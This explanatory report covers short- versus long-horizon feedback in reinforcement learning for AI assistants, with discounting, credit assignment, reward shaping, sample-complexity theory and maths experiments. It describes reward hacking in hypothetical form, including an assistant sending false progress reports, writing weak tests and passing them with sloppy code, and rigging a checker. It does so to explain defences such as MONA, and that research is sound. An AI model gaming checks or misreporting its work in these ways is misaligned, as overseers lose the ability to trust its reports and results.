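# Short-horizon feedback for training AI assistants and its trade-off with long-horizon objectives

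## What short-horizon and long-horizon feedback are

An AI assistant starts as a language model trained to predict text. Its developers teach it by example to follow instructions, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers have to decide when to give the reward and how much of the assistant's work it covers. Short-horizon feedback scores an action soon after the assistant takes it. Long-horizon feedback scores the outcome of a whole task, and the algorithm uses that score to adjust how the assistant behaves at every step leading to the outcome.

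Short-horizon and long-horizon feedback are nearly the same for a single chat reply, but they differ on long jobs, which assistants now do. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The figure came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. By November, METR's staff were describing the abilities that matter for AI research as growing fast and getting harder to measure, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

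### Where a reward can go

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a program that moves customer records out of an old database. The assistant reads documentation, drafts a plan, edits files, runs tests, fixes what fails and hands over the result. The job takes a day and 500 calls to tools such as a text editor and a command line.

*SPROUT* (2026), a framework for training software agents, divides such work into turns. In each turn, the agent acts and the computer returns some output. A developer could give a reward after every turn, by having a reviewer rate the latest edit, or at a milestone, such as the first time the program runs. *SPROUT* gives the reward at the end, when a verifier checks the finished work and returns 1 or 0, along with diagnostic information such as which tests failed. A developer could also wait some months, until the customer finds out whether the records survived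 intact. The user probably cares most about that result, but it comes far too late for most training runs.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) distinguishes a sparse reward, given only for a fully correct attempt, from a dense reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The dense reward carries more information but is also more lenient, since an attempt on entirely the wrong track can earn partial credit. Both are outcome feedback, meaning a reward based only on the final result of a whole attempt. Step feedback, also called process supervision, gives a reward for each intermediate step.

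### Policy, trajectory, return

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, provides the standard vocabulary. A state is the situation the system faces, which in the database job is the files, the test results and the conversation so far. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state, and in an assistant the trained model is the policy. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Each action brings a reward, which may be zero, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, not just the highest next reward, because, as Sutton and Barto point out, taking an immediate reward can cut off access to larger rewards later.

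Credit assignment means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its success or failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a failed 50-step trajectory, where a single score at the end doesn't show which step caused the failure. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares two failed coding attempts that both score zero. In one, the agent reproduces the bug and finds the responsible module but fails to finish, while in the other it browses unrelated files.

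Training algorithms handle this crudely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists GRPO as one of the two dominant methods. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. In its plain form, with a reward only at the end, it makes every action in an above-average attempt more likely, whether or not the action helped. If all the attempts score zero, the comparison provides no training signal.

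The reward itself can also be wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. An assistant hacks its reward in a single step if it sends its reviewer a false but reassuring progress report and gets a good rating for it. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In the database job, the assistant might write weak tests in the morning and then, in the afternoon, write sloppy code that passes them.

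Moving the reward to intermediate steps does not by itself solve this problem. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the method to the learner. The case for giving assistants feedback on intermediate steps rests largely on doubt that anyone can specify the desired outcome accurately enough for a long, open-ended task.

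### Discounting and the effective horizon

A reward that lies far ahead can count for less than one close at hand. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, rₖ is the reward k steps later, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the current action's reward counts, and the usual word for such training is myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh nearly as much as immediate ones.

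*POMRL* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the "effective planning horizon", a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still count in training. A reward of 1 at every step forever, discounted by a factor of γ per step, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the same as receiving that many rewards at full value.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
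| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

Steps beyond the cutoff still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight, which is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For ε = 5%, this gives 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99, about three times the rough figure.

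These horizons are measured in steps, not hours. In the job with 500 tool calls, even at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for passing the final tests would weigh only about 0.007 when training adjusts the first call, so the result would barely affect the morning's planning. Trainers who want the result to affect that planning can set γ at or very near 1. A developer's published γ may not show how far ahead the training looks. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that practitioners frequently optimise the undiscounted sum of rewards and use a discount only when they estimate the value of a state, meaning the return they expect from it.

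### Three scales that people confuse

People use "long-horizon" for at least three different quantities, and a training method can be long on one and short on another.

Task horizon is the length of a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures it in decisions or actions, and distinguishes it from how much text a model can read at once and whether the system remembers anything between sessions. METR uses human time instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. But difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Counts of actions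 also depend on what the developer treats as one action, which can be a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a whole tool call.

Feedback also differs in what the judge evaluates, which may be a step, a prediction or a result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a scoring model for each of the first two. Their process reward model learned to score intermediate steps from human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution; every step before it counted as correct. For their outcome reward model, every step was labelled by whether the solution ended in the right answer. Both models score each step, but the outcome model's score is a forecast of final success learned from results, and only the process model learned from human judgments of the reasoning. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction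 for coding agents. In their training experiments, a model's scores for unfinished attempts agreed with the eventual test results on only about 60–65% of the pairs compared, so a forecast cannot simply replace the result.

The remaining scale is the optimization horizon, or how many later steps' rewards training uses when it adjusts an action. This horizon can be long even when every step gets its own feedback. A trainer can score each of the 500 tool calls and still credit the first call with the sum of the scores that follow, and Farquhar and colleagues observed multi-step reward hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning with step-level rewards. Uesato and colleagues used a short horizon when they trained against their process model. They treated each reasoning step as a separate attempt, generated 96 candidates for it, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there.

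Ordinary chat training sits at the short end of all three. In the usual recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns scores such that the probability of preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The assistant then writes replies, and the attempt ends when the reward model scores the whole reply. Implementations usually set γ = 1, which means future rewards are not discounted, but the horizon is still a single step because nothing follows the reply. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the assistant wrote. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, a series of independent one-shot choices, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes many chat-training methods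 this way.

Training on final answers to maths problems is harder to classify as short-horizon or long-horizon. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) groups it with chat training, since the model gives one response, a rule checks it, and the episode ends. But if each line of reasoning counts as an action, the same check assigns credit across every line of the solution.

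| Training | Length of task | What the judge looks at | How far back credit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, from human ratings | One reply | The reply as a whole, before any consequences | Over that reply; nothing comes from later turns |
| Maths, on final answers | One problem, sometimes with long reasoning | The result | Over the whole written solution |
| Maths, graded by step | One problem in several steps | Each step | One step, or the whole solution if the trainer adds up the scores |
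| Coding agent, on final tests | Up to a day or more | The result | Over the whole attempt |

### A choice between two actions

Suppose the assistant has two options at some point in the database job. Action A is a quick fix that gets today's file to load. The reviewer likes it and gives 0.6, but the fix makes the rest of the work harder, so the assistant earns only 0.2 afterward. Action B is to write a checker for damaged records. It looks less impressive and earns 0.4, but the checker catches errors all afternoon, so the assistant earns 0.9 afterward.

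Training on immediate reward favors A, 0.6 to 0.4, while training on the full return favors B, 1.3 to 0.8. If the second reward comes one step after the first and is discounted by a factor γ, A is worth 0.6 + 0.2γ and B is worth 0.4 + 0.9γ, so B is worth more when γ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

A third option is for the reviewer to add to the immediate reward a forecast of how useful the action will be later. This is foresight approval, a judgement made before anyone sees the results, whereas hindsight feedback is a rating given after the rater has seen or simulated the consequences. If the forecasts are accurate, the totals are again 1.3 for B and 0.8 for A, so B scores higher even though training uses only the current step's reward. The true difference in later usefulness is 0.7, but the forecasts can be fairly inaccurate and B will still score higher, as long as the reviewer expects it to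 bring over 0.2 more than A later on. If the reviewer expects no difference, they will steer the assistant to A.

The 0.9 could instead come from a checker that the assistant has rigged to pass everything. B would still have the higher full return, so an assistant trained on that return would still learn B. But if a reviewer does not foresee the rigging and expects an honest checker to add only 0.1 later, B totals 0.5 against A's 0.8, and the assistant learns A. This happens without the reviewer detecting the rigging, because the total leaves out any later gain the reviewer did not foresee, including honest ones. Farquhar and colleagues built their method, MONA, on this property.

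Looking somewhat further ahead is not always better than looking one step ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an example in which one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted return, 50γ − 50γ², is zero at γ = 0 and at γ = 1 but reaches 12.5 at γ = 0.5. An agent with an intermediate horizon takes this branch because it discounts the later loss more than the earlier gain.

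### What is at issue

Short-horizon feedback is easier to learn from because it arrives sooner and points to particular steps. A single pass or fail result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and Chen and colleagues found this pattern throughout their survey of 1,547 papers. Theory and experiments are needed to determine how many attempts and how much computing short-horizon feedback saves.

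In the example, short-horizon feedback misses whatever part of B's later 0.9 the reviewer cannot predict. How much it misses depends on how much of a long task's value comes from steps that can be judged only by the outcome.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but that developers have more trouble using it for tasks like picking a new line of research, where it is unclear what counts as success or takes a long time to find out. When people oversee work of that kind over hours or days, there may be no trustworthy result to wait for, and training would then have to rely on the overseer's forecast, good or bad.

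## What learning theory says about waiting for the outcome

When an assistant learns from the result of a day's work, the training algorithm has to infer from one number which of several hundred actions helped. Learning theory estimates how many extra attempts this requires, which can be a modest or a prohibitive number depending on the conditions. These estimates are based on the policy gradient, the calculation that GRPO and related methods use to set how much more or less likely each action becomes.

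### The update for one action

Consider a single choice. The policy takes action a with probability π(a), which depends on the model's parameters, and the action earns reward r(a). The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over the possible actions. Training moves the parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Because ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a),

∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) r(a) = E[∇log π(a) · r(a)]

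where E is the average over actions the policy takes. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by letting the model act and multiplying each reward by ∇log π(a), the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely.

For an action in the middle of a long task, the whole return replaces r(a). That return includes rewards from before the action, which the action can't have affected. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its reinforcement learning tutorial, proves that these earlier rewards contribute nothing on average. The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = 0, and multiplying by a reward that is already fixed still gives zero. The proof fails for later rewards because they depend on the action. OpenAI gives the example of someone who chooses each morning, with even odds, between a jog and going to work early. Knowing what happened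 the day before doesn't change those odds, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out the jog.

The choice in the database job is a numerical example. Action A, the quick fix, earned a reward of 0.6 at once and 0.2 later. Action B, the checker for damaged records, earned 0.4 at once and 0.9 later. Suppose the assistant currently picks each half the time, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of B. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for B and −0.5 for A, and a positive update makes B more likely. Suppose also that the assistant had already earned a reward of 5 that morning.

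| Rewards credited to the action | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole return, including the earlier 5 | −2.9 | +3.15 | +0.125 |
| Rewards from the action onward | −0.4 | +0.65 | +0.125 |
| Immediate reward only | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| Rewards from the action onward, minus their average of 1.05 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Dropping the morning's rewards reduces the scatter around the average without changing the average itself. Dropping the later rewards reduces the scatter further but reverses the average, so training now favors A. The scatter is variance, and the error in the average is bias. A trainer can reduce variance by collecting more attempts, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, call bias "more pernicious" because it can lead training to a poor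 solution even with unlimited data.

In the last row, the trainer subtracts the average return expected before the assistant chooses. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that average, here −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B. Subtracting the average removes all the noise in this example because nothing after the choice is random.

### How the noise grows with length

In a real task the later rewards vary from attempt to attempt for reasons unrelated to the action. If each of T later rewards has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

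Var(r₁ + … + r_T) = Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ²

The variance of the sum of T rewards, each with variance σ², is Tσ² if the rewards are independent (ρ = 0) and T²σ² if they are fully correlated (ρ = 1). The number of attempts needed to detect a given effect grows in proportion to this variance.

Suppose 500 steps follow the choice, each step's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true difference between A and B is 0.5. To estimate that difference with a standard error of half its size, a trainer needs about 160 attempts with each action if the later rewards are independent, about 8,100 if every pair of them has a correlation of 0.1, and 80,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Rewards in long jobs are probably far from independent, since an assistant that misreads the database format in the morning will do badly at nearly everything that follows.

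The variance of a pass/fail outcome, by contrast, can't exceed 1/4, however long the task. But training multiplies that one result by the ∇log π of every action in the attempt, and most of those actions had little effect on it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that when the return is only weakly correlated with individual actions, the variance of the resulting gradient estimate grows nearly linearly with the number of steps. Each step's influence on the result also tends to shrink as tasks get longer, which makes it harder to detect.

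Discounting reduces the effective number of steps. *Evolution Strategies* calls it critical to the success of reinforcement learning on Atari games, where many actions have short-lived effects, but warns that it biases the gradient when effects last. Schulman and colleagues make this condition exact with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. Discounting in effect ignores responses much beyond the effective horizon, so it adds little bias if an action's influence has died out by then. In the database job, the checker's influence lasts all afternoon, so a much shorter horizon would leave out part of it.

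### Bringing later value forward

Reward shaping means adding artificial rewards along the way so that a system learns faster. Careless shaping changes what the system learns. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received extra reward meant to guide it toward a goal, and learned to ride in a loop, collecting it again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the share of records already moved to the new database. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

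r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a bonus when it makes progress and loses the same bonus when it loses that progress. Over a whole attempt, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, the return changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this in every environment, and showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

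A good potential gives the learner a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is.

The most useful potential is the value function, V(s), which is the current policy's expected return from each state. In the example, V is 1.05 before the choice, 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B. With γ = 1, the shaped reward for A is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.05 = −0.25, and for B it is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.05 = +0.25. These are the same advantages as before, but they are available as soon as the assistant acts. Schulman and colleagues show that, in general, using the exact value function as the potential makes all of an action's delayed effects on expected reward immediate.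 A trainer with perfect advantage estimates could therefore look only one step ahead and still get the right gradient, without the noise of everything that follows. There would be no trade-off between bias and variance.

Nobody has perfect value estimates for a day-long job. The value function also changes as the assistant improves, so the trainer has to keep re-estimating it. The new estimates can come from outcomes, which again requires running long attempts to the end, or from an overseer's forecasts.

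An error in the potential can teach the assistant the wrong action under one-step optimization, but a long optimization horizon can correct it. Suppose the overseer thinks that B leaves the job worth 0.3, when it is really worth 0.9. With one-step optimization, B scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.05 = −0.35, which is worse than A's −0.25, so the assistant learns to choose A. With a long optimization horizon, the afternoon yields 0.9 instead of the predicted 0.3, and training credits the extra 0.6 to B, bringing its total back to +0.25. MONA omits this correction because it would also reward B if the 0.9 came from a rigged checker.

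Trainers can also compromise between predicting rewards and waiting for them. Schulman and colleagues' estimator has a second setting, λ, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 it relies on the value function for everything after the next step, and at λ = 1 it uses the actual rewards. They tested it on simulated robots learning to walk. The two-legged robot did best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the rule 1/(1 − γ) gives a horizon of one to two seconds, in attempts that could last 20 seconds. They found λ = 0 too biased to work well. This compromise suits walking because a stumble affects the robot's speed almost at once.

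*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any fixed policy, even a mediocre one, can serve as step rewards if training adds them up over the whole attempt. On average, the sum equals the new policy's expected return minus the fixed policy's, so maximizing one maximizes the other. A developer can estimate the advantages by restarting the task many times from an intermediate point and recording how often it succeeds. The change in the success rate makes a better step reward than the rate itself. Each rate already includes later rewards, so adding up the rates counts those rewards repeatedly, which the paper shows can produce a suboptimal policy.

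### Looking less far ahead with an inaccurate model

A short horizon can help even when noise from later rewards is not the problem. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates from limited data how its actions change the world, then computes the best policy for that estimated world. The paper shows that planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the true goal can give better results on the true goal.

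One reason is that errors compound. If a model has an independent 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right and about a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred. Jiang and colleagues gave another reason, which resembles overfitting in statistics. With rewards held fixed, the set of policies that could be optimal under some model of the world grows with the horizon. A planner with little data therefore has more ways to pick a policy that only suits the errors in its model. In their experiments on small, randomly generated problems, the best planning horizon was longer when the planner had more data.

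*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a training schedule that starts with a short horizon and a heuristic, a rough guess at the long-term value of each state, and lengthens the horizon as the agent gathers experience. A shorter horizon requires fewer samples, but the agent then partly pursues the heuristic instead of the real return. At the shortest horizon, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, the same form as ordinary chat training.

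For an assistant, the overseer's forecast corresponds to the model. An overseer who can predict the next hour but not the next week has some reason to judge actions by their effects within that hour, and to look further ahead as experience accumulates. This argument doesn't depend on distrusting the assistant.

### How much an attempt can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses information theory to examine the disadvantage of waiting for the outcome. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text, then sees the actual token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, this reveals at most about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. The figure falls to about 11 bits if the model knows how common each token is, and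 to about 3 bits for a well-trained model that can use the context.

In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail result, the model learns at most one bit from each whole attempt. Ord notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and a later version used about 23,000, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

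One bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, a quantity called the binary entropy. It peaks when success is a coin toss. The table also shows how often GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight attempts, because all eight had the same result.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, at a million tokens per attempt | Groups of eight with no contrast |
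|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 million | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 million | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 million | 92% |

The entropy is the same at a 90% success rate as at 10%, and at 99% as at 1%. Ord points out that it therefore takes a lot of training to raise an already competent model above 99% reliability, which many practical uses require.

Feedback on each step raises the limit on how much information a model can get from one attempt. A reviewer who gives a yes/no verdict on each of 500 tool calls could supply up to 500 bits per attempt if the verdicts were independent and always right. If they are right only 65% of the time, the upper end of what Yao and colleagues found for unfinished coding attempts, each verdict is worth about 0.07 bits, and all 500 are worth about 33. That is still far more than the one bit available from a yes/no verdict on the outcome. However, this calculation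 assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the reviewer makes the same mistake every time, more verdicts only reinforce it. Separate rewards for segments of a long document also raise the limit, as does on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token that the learner writes.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model can learn from either kind of training. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly ever does. His best guess is that reinforcement learning will teach narrow skills in great depth but won't bring the broad, unplanned gains of pre-training.

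*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply from July that its author labels speculative, builds on the point about worth. It argues that most of what pre-training reveals is noise for a given task because it has nothing to do with success at it, while the reward's few bits are entirely about that success. The reply cites two observations. The first is that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten updates, far too few for pre-training to achieve anything. The second is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on pass/fail results, even though imitation gets a signal at every token and would win easily if only bits per token mattered.

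According to the reply, the bits are indeed scarce, so reinforcement learning can make only small changes to what the model already does and needs a strong base model that sometimes succeeds. Developers now prepare models for long tasks with "mid-training" on examples of similar work, which raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. The reply's argument explains why outcome feedback works today but does not show that it will keep working as tasks lengthen, because an attempt ten times longer still ends in one result.

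Progress since Ord wrote supports the optimists so far. He took the frontier to be tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed about half the time. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours at the same rate. Other things changed besides reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits it with opening up tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do however much computing they had at the time of use. Epoch AI was answering a companion essay, in which Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. It considers the data behind that estimate thin and cites an experiment in which a better algorithm than GRPO more than doubled the gains from added training.

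*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also claims, more broadly, that the methods that win at large scale tend to be unbiased, however noisy, because more computing can average away variance but can't remove bias. If so, short-horizon shortcuts that help a small system will hold back a large one, and developers with enough computing will wait for outcomes. But the author sets aside the possibility that the reward itself is wrong. When passing a test is a poor measure of what the customer wants, outcome feedback is biased too, and more computing makes the assistant better at passing the test.

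### How many attempts a learner needs

Information limits cap how much a learner can learn from one attempt. Sample complexity is a more direct measure of how hard learning is, because it counts the attempts any learner needs to come within ε of the best achievable expected return. Three recent papers compare learners that see a reward at each of H steps with learners that see only the total reward or the final result. Depending on the assumptions, the difference in sample complexity ranges from almost none to exponential.

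Jia and colleagues give the most favorable result for outcome feedback. Their learner has a fixed collection of n recorded attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that expects them. The resulting error in estimating a policy's return is at most of order

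H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures coverage. C compares how often a policy takes each action in each state with how often the recorded attempts do, and is the largest such ratio. The error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, meaning as a fixed power of H, which is why they conclude that outcome feedback is no harder statistically up to such factors.

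It matters a lot that coverage is measured at each step rather than over whole sequences. Suppose the recorded attempts choose at random between two options at each of 500 steps, and the best policy always takes the first. If both options lead to the same next state, the best choice at each step appears in half the attempts, so C is 2, but the full best sequence appears only once in 2⁵⁰⁰ attempts. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole sequences, which made outcome feedback look hopeless.

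The step-by-step ratio is enough because different attempts pass through the same states. A learner might overrate the first half of an attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount, so the total is still right. But if many different first halves lead to the same state, and many different second halves start from it, the errors no longer cancel in every combination, and they show up in the totals.

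A language model's attempts at a task mostly don't share states. When each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, two attempts that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage by step is then essentially the same as coverage by whole trajectory. In the database job, two attempts that reach identical files by different routes are effectively in the same state for the remaining work. A learner that recognized this could recover some of the benefit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will.

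Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses its own attempts instead of receiving a fixed collection. Under a similar coverage condition, and with function classes rich enough to represent the true rewards and values, their algorithm needs on the order of H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by factors for coverage and for the complexity of the function classes. That is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. To separate the contributions of different steps, their algorithm follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterward, for each value of h. It also estimates rewards and values together. The paper shows that learning a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can keep the learner from ever collecting the data that would correct the model.

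They also constructed a family of two-step problems that are much harder to learn from outcome feedback than from step rewards. The learner knows exactly how its actions change the state, and the reward at each step depends in a simple way on d features. About d²/ε² attempts are enough if the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. The simple form of the step rewards lets the learner generalize from a few attempts to all the actions it hasn't tried, and adding the two rewards together destroys that form. The problem then becomes as hard as searching a d-dimensional space for one direction when the reward is flat for every guess that isn't almost exactly right. Since there are only two steps, the difficulty comes from the number of distinct actions rather than the length of the task. There are too many actions to try, so the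 coverage condition fails, and the learner no longer has the step rewards to compensate.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed collection of attempts. They prove that when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a learner that sees only a noisy total needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, and that an algorithm can achieve this, apart from logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for a learner that sees each step's reward is of order H³/ε². For the 500-step job, the extra factor of H would mean roughly 500 times as many attempts in the worst case.

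A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. To get the total right within ε, the learner must get each of H steps right within about ε/H. A noisy total between 0 and H can have a variance of order H². Averaging noise with variance H² down to a precision of ε/H takes H² ÷ (ε/H)² = H⁴/ε² attempts. Ren and Xie's hard case is a simple chain with two actions at each step and good coverage, so neither exploration nor an unpredictable environment explains the number of attempts needed. The dependence on H is the same when the totals are replaced with comparisons between pairs of attempts, the usual form of human feedback.

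All of this assumes that the objective is a sum, so partial success counts. Ren and Xie also consider an objective that equals 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, for which the number of attempts needed can grow as 2^H. The hard case works like a combination lock with H two-position dials. Only one of the 2^H combinations opens the lock, and an attempt with one dial wrong looks the same as an attempt with all of them wrong. To bring the expected shortfall below 1/8, a learner needs at least 2^(H − 2) recorded attempts, which is 256 for 10 dials and about 268 million for 30. If every dial clicked in the right position, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because any dial that didn't click must belong in its other position.

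A trained language model starts with some skill, unlike a learner turning the lock's dials at random. If it gets each of 500 steps right 99.9% of the time, independently, it completes the whole job about 61% of the time and has plenty of successes to learn from. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 0.7% of attempts, and at 95% in fewer than one in a hundred billion. Outcome feedback can therefore work very well on tasks the model has nearly mastered and fail completely on somewhat harder ones. Real tasks are also easier to learn than the lock, because an agent that breaks something can often see the error message and fix the problem, and a developer can check milestones along the way.

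The theorems also leave out the computing and human labor behind each attempt they count. Labeling every step of a 500-step job by hand takes much more work than running one test at the end. Their algorithms also require searching for the best-fitting reward and value functions, which nobody can do exactly with a large neural network. Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap between step and outcome feedback in practice comes from the algorithms trainers use, not from a shortage of information in the outcomes. That is hard to test while coverage for language models is so poorly understood.

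The largest omission is error in the step rewards. In all three papers, the step rewards are the true components of the objective, so seeing them can only help. A reviewer's score for the assistant's latest edit is an opinion about how much the edit will help, and training on that score with a short optimization horizon builds the reviewer's errors into the goal. The theorems show how much waiting for the outcome hurts learning when step rewards are accurate, but they don't cover the harm from trusting a reviewer who is sometimes wrong.

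## Training experiments that compare step feedback with outcome feedback

Training experiments can test whether the extra information in step feedback is worth the errors that human and model judges make. Researchers started with mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of reasoning.

### Early experiments on maths problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For outcome training, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write solutions to about 7,000 training problems, and trained it to imitate those that reached the right answer. For the simplest kind of step training, they trained it to imitate complete solutions that people had written. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a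 reward model chose among them.

The study counted solutions with wrong final answers. Among solutions with the right answer, it also counted those in which human annotators found at least one faulty step.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
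| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with outcome feedback got nearly as many answers right, and this feedback required only one to four tokens of human labeling per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But their reasoning was worse. In one solution, a model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks every two days. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error in a solution, and 31.7% if one was enough.

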